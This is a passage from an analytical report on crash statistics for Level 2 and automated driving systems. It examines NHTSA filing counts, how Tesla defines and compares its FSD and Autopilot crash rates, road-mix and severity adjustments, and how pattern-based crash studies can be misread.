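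Rounding can't explain the difference. The NTSB's counts and ranges for individual manufacturers allow a total of no more than about 2,930.

Rapid growth in late 2025 does not explain it either. If companies had filed at NHTSA's estimated rate from June 16, 2025, about 2,000 of the NTSB's incidents would come from the last six and a half months of the period, leaving fewer than 900 for the first four years. But NHTSA had counted 392 crashes by May 2022, and Tesla alone reported another 510 between August 2022 and August 2023. Those counts total 902 and leave out about two years of reports.

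Filings could have jumped in 2026, but the increase would have to be very large. The other manufacturers together have averaged about 100 reports a year, so unless they began reporting far more, Tesla would have to go from about 540 a year to 3,600. Tesla was reviewing its older data for missed crashes in late 2025 and might then have filed a large batch of late reports, but a nearly sevenfold increase would still be surprising just after NHTSA had narrowed the criteria.

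Differences in counting also seem too small to explain the gap. NHTSA's estimate already excludes updates, which it counts separately at 333 a year. Duplicate reports from different companies would have to average almost six per crash, although the rules are designed to produce one. The NTSB left out incidents from developers testing automated driving systems, and it may also have left out the "Other" file. Those omissions would have to total about 3,000 reports a year to close the gap.

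The most likely explanation is that NHTSA's estimate is too high. The agency originally described 3,704 as a high-end figure, and by "consistent" it may mean only that actual filings have not exceeded it. If companies file about 640 reports a year and each takes two hours, the initial reports take about 1,300 hours a year, not the 7,396 that NHTSA estimates. That would weaken the industry's complaint about the burden, at least for the reports themselves.

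Counting the different Report IDs in the current Level 2 file, which covers the 11 months to May 15, 2026, would directly test NHTSA's estimate. The file should contain about 3,400 if the estimate is right, but only about 580 if companies kept filing at the average rate in the NTSB's figures. The gap remains unexplained until NHTSA publishes its own count or explains its method.

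## Crash rates published by manufacturers, and the comparison with ordinary driving

A manufacturer that publishes its own crash rate avoids some of the problems in the federal records. It knows how far its cars drove with the system on, and data from the cars can usually show whether the system was on before a crash. But readers still need a comparison to judge the rate, because one crash per 5 million miles may be ordinary for new cars driven on freeways by middle-aged owners.

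Tesla is the most useful case because it publishes rates with and without its systems, along with its definitions. General Motors provides less information. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) reports that the company claims zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles for Super Cruise. The driver of a car hit from behind is rarely at fault, so this count could leave out many crashes caused by a system that braked too abruptly.

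### Tesla's figures and definitions

Tesla has published quarterly figures for Autopilot since 2018. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025). The US average, given for comparison, was one per 702,000 miles. InsideEVs noted that the Autopilot figure had worsened for three quarters in a row.

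In November 2025 Tesla added a separate report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its Level 2 system for city streets and highways. Tesla updates the report every quarter using the latest twelve months of driving, as O'Kane (2025) reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*.

The February 2026 update is especially useful because it included crash counts. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion FSD miles in the United States and Canada. The other figures come from Internet Info Agency (2026).

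| Driving | Major collisions | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|
| FSD on | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Manual, Tesla with active safety features | 16,131 | 2.18 million |
| Manual, Tesla without them | – | 860,000 |
| US average, all vehicles | – | 660,000 |

Active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, work while the driver steers and controls the speed. Teslas without them are mainly early models.

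By July 2026 the figures had risen slightly, to 5.5 million miles with FSD and 2.2 million for manual driving with active safety features, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, notes that by November the company was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

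Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for European approval of FSD, defines major and minor collisions. In a major collision, an airbag or another restraint with an explosive charge fires in the Tesla. In a minor collision, no such restraint fires, but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Sensors detect both kinds, so nobody at Tesla has to judge how serious a crash was or who caused it.

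Tesla counts a crash as an FSD crash if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla reasons that drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over, so the count should include crashes in which the driver or the system disengaged FSD shortly before impact. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that drivers can need much longer than five seconds to respond to something unexpected. The General Order uses a 30-second window. If a crash happens 12 seconds after the driver switches FSD off, Tesla counts it as manual driving, which lowers the FSD crash rate and slightly raises the manual rate it is compared with.

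Tesla considers its own manually driven cars the "most direct and statistically valid" comparison group because they belong to the same fleet and send data in the same way. This helps because if broken antennas prevent 10 percent of major collisions from being reported in both modes, the ratio of the two crash rates is still correct. The ratio would be wrong if FSD crashes destroyed the antenna more often, perhaps because more of them happen at highway speed.

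In the table, Teslas with FSD on go eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. Most of that gap exists without FSD, since modern Teslas under manual control already go 3.3 times as far as the average vehicle. Teslas with FSD on go 2.4 times as far as those driven manually, and only this factor could be an effect of FSD.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

Two crash rates can isolate the effect of a driving system only if they count equally severe crashes, on similar roads, with similar drivers, in vehicles of similar age, in the same places and over the same period. Scanlon, Teoh and Kidd (2025), in *RAVE Checklist*, made recommendations for studies of this kind, though for automated driving systems. Tesla's comparison with the US average falls short on every condition:

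| Condition | Tesla with FSD on | US average | Probably favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A restraint fires in the Tesla | A passenger vehicle in the crash needs a tow | FSD |
| Roads | Mostly highways | All roads | FSD |
| Drivers | Tesla owners, few of them under 25 | All drivers | FSD |
| Vehicle age | Tesla average: 4.1 years | 12.8 years | FSD |
| Place | Where Tesla owners use FSD, including Canada | The whole United States | Unclear |
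| Period | Latest twelve months | 2023 | Unclear |

The average ages come from Reuters (2026), which examined Tesla's method and asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review it. Waymo does better on several of these conditions in its published comparisons because it compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities and adjusts for road type.

Tesla's data gives some idea of how much the vehicle affects crash rates. When driven manually, its older cars without active safety features have about 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as its newer ones. The features may not explain the whole difference, because the older cars may also have different kinds of owners.

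### Severity thresholds

To calculate the US average, Tesla divides the country's total mileage by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The estimate comes from a federal sample of these crashes. Tesla chose this sample because tow-away crashes seemed the closest match to airbag crashes. It rejected a broader federal database because about 72 percent of the crashes in it involved only property damage, and the database of fatal crashes because it was too narrow.

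Airbag crashes in Teslas are not a close match for tow-away crashes in the sample, since many cars need a tow after a crash that fires no airbag. The sample also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have compared airbag crashes in both. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, did this for Reuters. Tesla claimed at the time that its cars went ten times as far between crashes, for Autopilot and FSD combined, but by his figures they went about three times as far.

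If the same correction applies to the February 2026 table, the US average becomes roughly one airbag crash per 2 million miles, and FSD's advantage shrinks from eightfold to about 2.7-fold. Manually driven modern Teslas, at one crash per 2.18 million miles, would be close to that average, which covers much older vehicles. That seems poor for modern cars, but Tesla's rate looks somewhat worse because it also counts crashes in which only a seat-belt tensioner fires.

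The national figure for minor collisions is weaker still because no national count of minor collisions goes into it. Tesla calculates it from its own cars:

US minor rate = US major rate × (manual Tesla minor rate / manual Tesla major rate)

Any error in the US rate for major collisions therefore carries over to the rate for minor ones. Tesla also uses the crash pattern of manually driven Teslas to split the US average between highways and other roads. It argues that its fleet is a reasonable stand-in because it has more than three million vehicles spread across every US state. But the split assumes that other cars have the same mix of crashes as Teslas.

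The mismatch goes beyond Tesla. In a review of crash databases that he revised in 2025, Noah Goodall found that they use incompatible severity thresholds. The thresholds described so far would treat the same four crashes very differently:

| Crash of a Tesla with FSD on | General Order | Tesla's major collisions | Federal tow-away sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hits a guardrail and needs a tow; no airbag fires, nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |
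| It clips a cyclist at low speed and drives away; no restraint fires | Yes | No | No |
| A seat-belt tensioner fires; nobody goes to a hospital and the car drives away | No | Yes | No |
| It pushes a car whose airbags fire and which needs a tow; nothing fires in the Tesla | Yes | No | Yes, and both vehicles count |

The last column shows which crashes would qualify for the sample if the police recorded them. Investigators study only some of the crashes that qualify.

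A crash rate can depend heavily on how severe a crash must be to count. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a study that recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. After he corrected for age, those drivers had, per 100 million miles, 27 crashes in which an airbag deployed, 668 that were severe or worth reporting to the police, and 2,602 of all kinds. The highest rate was 96 times the lowest, although all three covered the same drivers and miles.

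### Crashes missing from police data

Most figures on ordinary driving come from police reports, and many crashes never produce one. Drivers may settle privately, or the police may not come when called. Reporting thresholds also differ between jurisdictions. According to Tesla, NHTSA estimates that the police do not hear about 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of those with injuries. Goodall cites older estimates of 24 and 15 percent for the same two groups, and says another 24 and 9 percent reached the police but never entered the records.

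If 60 percent of property-damage crashes are missing from police records, the true number is 2.5 times the police count. For injury crashes, it is about 1.5 times the police count, based on the newer estimate.

Because police records miss many crashes, a system looks worse than ordinary driving if its maker detects nearly every crash. For example, a system and a group of ordinary drivers might each have 4 property-damage crashes per million miles. If the company records all 4 of its crashes but the police record only 1.6 of the drivers' crashes, the system appears 2.5 times as dangerous. The Waymo researchers dealt with this problem by excluding scrapes that a human driver would not have reported.

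Many Level 2 manufacturers have the opposite problem because they miss even more crashes than the police do. The ratio of the two detection probabilities determines the error:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (share the company detects / share the police record)

If a company learns of about 10 percent of its injury crashes and the police record 68 percent of everyone else's, a system that is no safer than ordinary driving will appear to have 85 percent fewer injury crashes. If the company learned of 90 percent, the same system would appear to have 32 percent more.

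For airbag crashes, the error should be smaller because drivers are more likely to call the police after a violent impact. Benedetti's threefold figure may still be a little low because of underreporting. If the police miss 10 percent of ordinary airbag crashes and Tesla misses none, the like-for-like advantage would be 3.3-fold.

### The road-mix effect

Even with identical crash definitions and complete reporting, a system can look safer simply because drivers use it on safer roads. Suppose that both a Level 2 system and manual driving have 1 crash per million miles on freeways and 4 on other roads. Drivers use the system mostly on freeways:

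| | Share of miles on freeways | Calculation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90% | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 | 1.3 |
| Manual | 40% | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 4 | 2.8 |

The system's overall crash rate is 54 percent lower than that of manual driving, although switching it on doesn't change the rate on either type of road. A system that raised the crash rate by 50 percent on both would still appear safer. Its rates would be 1.5 and 6, for an overall rate of 1.95, which is 30 percent below the overall manual rate.

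The remedy is to calculate a rate for each road type and then combine the rates using the same mix of road types for both modes. If the system in the table had driven 40 percent of its miles on freeways, its rate would be 2.8, the same as manual driving.

Tesla's European dossier contains enough data to do this for North America from January to October 2025. It compares FSD in cars with Tesla's newer Hardware 4 computer with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features.

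| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD, major collisions per million miles | Manual, major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

Arterials are main through roads, collectors link neighborhoods to them, and local access roads are mostly residential streets. FSD's overall rate is 61 percent lower than the manual rate. If FSD were driven on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 0.262, or 48 percent lower. With 382 FSD collisions, the random error is modest, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted reduction is about 42 to 54 percent.

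The mix of roads explains part of FSD's advantage, but far from all of it. FSD has the lower crash rate on each of the four road types. This comparison by road type is the best evidence in Tesla's favor, and much more informative than the comparison with the US average.

The comparison still does not show that FSD prevents nearly half of major collisions. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, all of which affect when people switch FSD on. If drivers take over in heavy rain or at a confusing intersection, the hardest miles on each type of road count as manual driving. Koopman cites sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD shut off and also raises the risk for the human who takes over.

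The cars and drivers may differ as well. All the FSD cars have the newer computer, while the manual group appears to include older models. People who pay for FSD may drive differently from other owners. Comparing the same drivers in the same cars, with the system on and off, would remove some of these differences, but drivers would still choose when to use it.

The five-second rule also affects this comparison. If one in five crashes within the General Order's 30-second window happened more than five seconds after the driver switched FSD off, counting them as FSD crashes would reduce FSD's advantage from 48 to about 35 percent. The one-in-five figure is only a guess, and some of those later crashes would have nothing to do with FSD.

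The road mix can also change over time. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 percent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 percent in its October 2026 report. At the highway and non-highway crash rates in the European dossier, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7 percent.

### How a 43 percent advantage became 10 percent

Tesla did not publish Autopilot crash rates by road type, so Goodall had to get the missing information from other sources. He used Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 to compare Autopilot with manual driving with active safety features on. (He labels these modes Level 3 and Level 2 in the abstract, but correctly describes Autopilot as Level 2 and the safety features as Level 1 in the body.) On average, the crash rate was 43 percent lower with Autopilot than with manual driving.

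Goodall estimated where people used Autopilot from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. About 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. He treated those roads as freeways. He took the relative risk from the study of 3,500 drivers, which found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. He then recalculated both rates for that study's mix of 28 percent freeway and 72 percent other roads.

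For the first quarter of 2021, the steps for Autopilot were as follows:

1. Tesla's figure was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If f is the freeway rate, then 0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9.
2. This gives 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads.
3. With the new mix, the rate is 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9, or about 38.6.

The same procedure raised the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had roughly that mix. The adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 51 to 22 percent in that quarter and from 43 to 10 percent over all 11 quarters. Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate in two of the 11 quarters.

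The result depends heavily on the relative risk of 2.01. Calling that number k, the adjustment simplifies to:

adjusted ratio = raw ratio × (0.30 + 0.70k) / (0.93 + 0.07k)

The raw ratio is 0.57, so other values of k would give quite different answers:

| Crash rate off freeways, relative to freeways (k) | Autopilot's adjusted crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 43% lower |
| 2.0, Goodall's figure | 10% lower |
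| 2.3 | About the same |
| 3.5 | About a third higher |

The last row is plausible. In Tesla's 2025 data, manually driven cars with active safety features had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Those figures come from later years and use a different definition of highway, so they do not show that Autopilot was more dangerous than manual driving, but they are enough to show that a ratio taken from other drivers cannot settle the question.

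Goodall also assumed that, apart from Autopilot's effect, driving on a given type of road was equally risky with Autopilot on or off. But drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in a lane. This would make Autopilot's adjusted crash rate look better than it should.

He adjusted separately for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1 percent were under 25, compared with 12 percent of licensed US drivers, and drivers that young have about twice the average crash rate. If Tesla drivers had the same age distribution as US drivers, Tesla's crash rates would be about 11 percent higher. Age affects comparisons with the general public more than comparisons between two driving modes in the same fleet, as long as people of different ages use Autopilot about equally. The survey covered owners, who are not always the drivers.

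### When the published figures change

In January 2023 Tesla replaced all its past quarterly figures. It said the old figures had included events in which no restraint deployed, crashes counted more than once, and invalid or duplicate mileage records. Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive and compared them with the new ones.

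Tesla's revisions to the Autopilot crash rate were moderate, with an increase of 12.7 percent in one quarter, a decrease of 10.8 percent in another, and an average change of −3.6 percent. For manual driving, it had previously reported separate rates with and without active safety features, and now merged the two. The combined rate should lie between the two separate rates, but in 8 of the 11 quarters it was higher than both.

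For the first quarter of 2020, the old rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 64.1 without, and the new combined rate was 61.3. A combined rate of 61.3 would require 86 percent of manual miles to be driven without those features. That is hard to believe, because Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and unusual ways of classifying crashes, but could not establish which was right.

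The merger made Autopilot look much better. Over the same 11 quarters, its crash rate was 43 percent lower than that of manual driving with active safety features in the old reports, and about 62 percent lower than that of all manual driving in the revised ones, mostly because the revised manual rate was higher.

The recent figures contain a similar unexplained difference. Tesla's Autopilot report for the third quarter of 2025 gives one crash per 993,000 miles without Autopilot, while the FSD report of February 2026 gives one per 2.18 million miles for manual driving with active safety features. Including cars without those features can't explain the difference, since they drove less than 1 percent of the manual miles in the European dossier. The reports cover somewhat different periods, but that should not change the crash rate by a factor of two. Using 2.18 million as the baseline would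 cut Autopilot's advantage from 6.4 times to 2.9 times.

Outsiders can't resolve such questions because Tesla does not publish a list of the crashes behind its rates. The General Order files are a poor substitute because they use different criteria and Tesla's redactions are, according to Koopman, more extensive than any other company's. In a June 2026 letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims and urged it to make companies disclose the mileage, road types, operating conditions and underlying data for any safety statistics they publish. The month before, NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about Tesla's safety claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment on the statistics.

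## What the records can show: trends, crash patterns and possible defects

Estimating a trend requires less information than estimating a crash rate. To tell whether the rate is rising or falling, an analyst needs to know how much the exposure and the detection probability have changed, but not their actual values. The General Order data therefore suit trend analysis better than rate estimation, but only if the analyst has some idea of how fast use of the system is growing.

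### Comparing two dates

Dividing the formula for expected reports at a later date by the same formula at an earlier date gives

R₂ / R₁ = (λ₂ / λ₁) × (M₂ / M₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

If the detection probability p stays constant, the last fraction equals 1 and drops out, whether the manufacturer hears about 90 percent of its crashes or 10 percent. Exposure M drops out only if people drive just as far with the system on in both periods, which is unlikely while sales are growing. Solving for the change in the true crash rate gives

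λ₂ / λ₁ = (R₂ / R₁) / [(M₂ / M₁) × (p₂ / p₁)]

Suppose a manufacturer's reports rise from 100 in one year to 150 in the next. The true rate may have gone either way:

| Change in exposure | Detection probability | Calculation | Change in true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | 1.5 / 1 | 50% higher |
| 60% more | Constant | 1.5 / 1.6 | 6% lower |
| 60% more | Rises from 50% to 75% | 1.5 / (1.6 × 1.5) | 37.5% lower |
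| 60% more | Falls from 75% to 50% | 1.5 / (1.6 × 0.67) | 41% higher |

Chance also affects the calculated change in the rate. With only 100 and 150 reports, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second row runs from a 27 percent fall to a 21 percent rise, so the analyst could not say whether the rate had risen or fallen. The third row shows a clear fall, with an interval from about 20 to 51 percent.

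### Conditions for a usable trend

The formula works best for one manufacturer at a time. In a combined count, the average detection probability shifts whenever a company with good telematics gains or loses market share. Tesla also files about 85 percent of the Level 2 reports, so a trend in the whole file is mostly a trend in Tesla's reports.

Both dates should fall under the same version of the rules. If they don't, an analyst can count only crashes that every version covers. Crashes with airbag deployments are a good choice because they have always been reportable and telematics detects them better than most other crashes. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly because changing it could make new reports hard to compare with old ones. It also wanted to allow for the handover between system and driver, and for drivers confused about which mode the car is in.

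Crash counts from two periods are comparable only if the company detects crashes equally well in both. The records allow a rough check because they include how the company first heard about each crash. If reports from telematics double in a year while those from complaints stay flat, the company has probably become better at detecting crashes. If both double, more driving or a higher crash rate is the more likely reason. Late reports keep arriving for months, so both periods also need the same amount of time for reports to come in.

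Knowing how much use grew is the hardest condition to meet, but a range can be enough. If reports doubled while use grew by 30 to 60 percent, the crash rate rose by 25 to 54 percent, as long as detection stayed constant.

Public figures give only a wide range for the growth in driving with Tesla's FSD. In its investigations, NHTSA put the number of equipped cars at 2.41 million in October 2024, 2.88 million in October 2025 and 3.20 million in March 2026, an increase of a third in 17 months. Miles driven with FSD may have grown faster. By February 2026 Tesla had counted 8.2 billion FSD miles in all, of which about 4.4 billion came from the latest twelve months in the United States and Canada. That leaves at most 3.8 billion miles for all earlier driving, so miles grew by at least 16 percent year on year. If two-thirds of those earlier miles came from the previous twelve months, the growth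 was about 74 percent, and a 50 percent rise in FSD crash reports would mean a lower crash rate.

Even a sound trend does not isolate the software, because owners may also start using the system on riskier roads.

### Crash patterns without mileage

Analysts can also study what kinds of crashes the records contain, which doesn't require mileage data. The results are hard to interpret, though, because the share of crashes that are of one type doesn't measure the risk of having that type of crash.

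Ding, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory analysis of injury severity under different levels of driving automation*, studied 1,001 Level 2 crashes from NHTSA's data and 548 Level 4 crashes from California. About 67 percent of the Level 2 crashes happened on highways, while 94 percent of the Level 4 crashes happened in more urban settings. To learn from this whether highways are more dangerous for Level 2 cars, one has to know how much of the driving happens there. If s is the highway share of crashes and m the highway share of engaged miles, then

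highway rate / rate elsewhere = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − m) / m]

With s at 67 percent, the answer depends entirely on m:

| Highway share of engaged miles | Crash rate on highways, relative to other roads |
|---|---|
| 50% | Twice as high |
| 67% | The same |
| 93% | 85% lower |

The last figure for m is the one that Goodall used for Autopilot, although the 1,001 crashes also involve other systems.

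Ding and colleagues sensibly modeled the two levels of automation separately. They found that weather, the type of driver, and contact at the front or rear of the car all affected how severe injuries were once a crash had happened. Such a model can't show what makes crashes likely. For example, if heavy traffic doubled the number of crashes but halved the share with serious injuries, a severity model would make heavy traffic look protective.

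Some authors use the records cautiously. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) counts crashes by road type to help choose scenarios for safety tests, and warns that the shares are not estimates of risk. One of its filters removes crashes with no known injury, including those of unknown severity. This removes many Level 2 crashes, because companies did not report the severity of three-quarters of those in NHTSA's 2022 summary. In a February 2026 presentation on 1,493 crashes of Level 4 and 5 vehicles, NHTSA analyst Espeland (2026) described her figures as descriptive statistics and made no safety claims.

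The most careful comparison so far, Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), covers only automated driving systems. Jang reduced 3,773 reports to 2,450 distinct incidents, compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes, and used a large language model to sort the narratives into the crash types that federal statisticians use. Single-vehicle crashes were 0.19 to 0.56 times as common among driverless vehicles' crashes as among human drivers' crashes, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path were 0.23 to 0.46 times as common.

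These are ratios of shares. Jang points out that they cannot reveal whether the vehicles crash more or less often overall. The link to rates is

rate ratio for one crash type = overall rate ratio × share ratio

If a system crashed five times as often per mile as human drivers, and the share of its crashes that were single-vehicle was 0.4 times the human share, it would still have twice as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers.

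Jang also documents ways the data can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Fleet operators collect a car that cannot resume driving itself even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a poor sign of severity. Backing crashes looked ten times overrepresented when Jang counted every tow, but none remained when the count included only tows of the other vehicle. The narratives can also mislead, because the companies write them. The structured data identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the narratives.

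Extending this method to Level 2 would be difficult. It relies on narratives, and Tesla, which files most Level 2 reports, redacts heavily.

### Reading shares as risks

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) claimed more than their data support in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They collected 1,099 Level 4 crashes, 1,001 Level 2 crashes and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Their best-known result is that crashes of automated driving systems are 5.25 times as likely as human drivers' crashes at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely in turns. They suggest that changing light may interfere with the sensors.

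A case-control study in medicine compares people who have a disease with similar people who do not. Here, both groups had crashed. The odds ratio of 5.25 therefore describes how common dawn and dusk are among two sets of crashes, after matching for other conditions. It would also be high if the automated vehicles simply drove more at those hours. Suppose a robotaxi has half the human crash rate at every hour of the day, but does 20 percent of its driving at dawn or dusk, compared with 5 percent for human drivers. Then 20 percent of its crashes happen at those hours, compared with 5 percent of theirs, and the odds ratio is

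(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = 4.75

A reader who mistook this for a measure of risk would think the robotaxi is nearly five times as dangerous at dusk, when it is half as dangerous. The direction of the published result is also not robust. Before matching, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of automated-vehicle crashes (3.5 percent, with both levels combined) than of human-driven ones (4.9 percent).

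Combining Level 2 and Level 4 crash records creates a different problem. Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, merged the two files into 2,703 rows and kept 2,380 after cleaning. They sorted these into four clusters and searched each for association rules. An association rule is a statement such as "crashes on highways tend to involve airbags". Analysts judge it partly by comparing how often the second feature appears in crashes that have the first with how often it appears in all crashes.

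Pooling can produce such rules from nothing. In this invented example, the road makes no difference to airbags at either level:

| | Crashes | On highways | Highway crashes with an airbag deployment | Other crashes with an airbag deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 1,000 | 670 | 60% | 60% |
| Level 4 | 1,000 | 60 | 10% | 10% |
| Pooled | 2,000 | 730 | 56% | 23% |

In the pooled data, airbags seem to deploy more than twice as often on highways because Level 2 crashes are mostly on highways and enter the database mainly when they are serious, while companies must report many minor Level 4 crashes. Clustering the data first helps only to the extent that the clusters separate the levels. Palit and colleagues included the level among the variables, but they also turned categories into arbitrary numbers. If clear weather is 1, rain 2 and snow 3, the algorithm treats clear weather as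 closer to rain than to snow.

They also filled in missing numbers with the most common value, which makes common conditions look even more common. They removed duplicates by Report ID alone, so if two companies reported the same crash, both reports would have stayed in. Their main geographic finding, that crashes concentrate in San Francisco and Los Angeles, followed by Austin and Phoenix, largely reflects where robotaxis operate.

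### Quasi-induced exposure

Researchers who lack mileage data can sometimes estimate exposure from the crashes themselves. When one driver causes a two-vehicle crash, the other is involved mostly by chance, so a method called *quasi-induced exposure* treats these blameless drivers as a random sample of traffic. If 15 percent of them were driving pickup trucks, pickups probably make up about 15 percent of the traffic at those places and times. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* uses this method to estimate how much men and women drive.

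Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, give the usual formula:

involvement ratio = group's share of responsible drivers / group's share of blameless drivers

If young people make up 40 percent of at-fault drivers in crashes and 25 percent of drivers not at fault, their ratio is 1.6, meaning they cause 60 percent more crashes than expected from their share of the driving.

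The method depends on the blameless drivers being representative. One standard check compares those in two-vehicle crashes with those in three-vehicle crashes, who are even more likely to be there by chance. *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina* makes this comparison using 90,467 two-vehicle and 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. But the assumption can fail. In 114,666 Michigan crashes, Zhang and colleagues found that people aged 15 to 30 made up 33 percent of the blameless drivers when the other driver had failed to yield, and 25 percent when the other driver had failed to stop in time. With young drivers making up 40 percent of those responsible, their involvement ratio would be 1.2 by the first measure and 1.6 by the second.

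For a Level 2 system, the full method requires a database of all crashes that shows which cars had the system engaged, and police records do not reliably show this. A simpler version uses only rear-end collisions. In a rear-end collision between two human drivers, one vehicle strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio of striking to struck vehicles is 1. For a given system, the ratio is the number of times its cars strike other vehicles divided by the number of times other drivers strike them. Mileage cancels because both counts come from the same driving.

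Jang applied this to driverless vehicles and found a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The driverless vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that someone ran into them. If they are rear-ended more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang found no sign of this in how the vehicles were moving at impact, but a test on crash data alone can't rule it out.

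Abdel-Aty and Ding's figures allow a similar calculation for Level 4 vehicles in autonomous mode and under human control. They counted 252 crashes in which a human driver hit a Level 4 vehicle from behind, and the Level 4 vehicle was in autonomous mode in 64 percent of them. In another 67 crashes, the Level 4 vehicle hit the one ahead, and a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle in 72 percent of those.

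| Mode | Struck from behind | Striking the vehicle ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 161 | 19 | 0.12 |
| Human driving | 91 | 48 | 0.53 |

They took the pattern as a sign that human drivers may react more slowly. But if a test driver sees a collision coming and grabs the wheel, the crash can be counted in the human row instead of the autonomous one, which would lower the upper ratio and raise the lower one.

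With Level 2 reports, unequal detection spoils the method. The reported ratio is

striking / struck = (λₛₜᵣᵢₖᵢₙg × pₛₜᵣᵢₖᵢₙg) / (λₛₜᵣᵤcₖ × pₛₜᵣᵤcₖ)

and the detection probabilities cancel only if they are equal. Tesla's telematics depends mainly on a restraint firing, and a frontal impact is more likely to set off an airbag than a hit from behind. Suppose a system's cars strike 100 vehicles and other drivers strike them 100 times, with both kinds of crash meeting the reporting criteria. If the manufacturer detects 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second, the ratio is 4 and the system looks terrible, although the true ratio is 1.

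### Finding defects from a few similar crashes

Defect investigators can start with much less data than a crash rate requires. If a system repeatedly fails in the same way under the same conditions, that similarity is evidence of a common cause, however many miles the fleet has driven.

General Order reports prompted NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, according to the opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). Investigators had found four reports of crashes after a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian. Four crashes among 2.41 million equipped cars would not stand out in any statistical test, and NHTSA gave no crash rate.

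| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 28, 2023 | Fatal crash |
| June 27, 2024 | Tesla submits its General Order report on that crash |
| June 28, 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility |
| October 17, 2024 | NHTSA opens the preliminary evaluation with four crashes |
| March 18, 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis with nine crashes |
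| July 2, 2026 | NHTSA asks Tesla for mileage |

NHTSA based the upgrade on how the crashes happened. In those it had reviewed, it found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to NHTSA's upgrade notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also listed six more recent General Order reports to examine.

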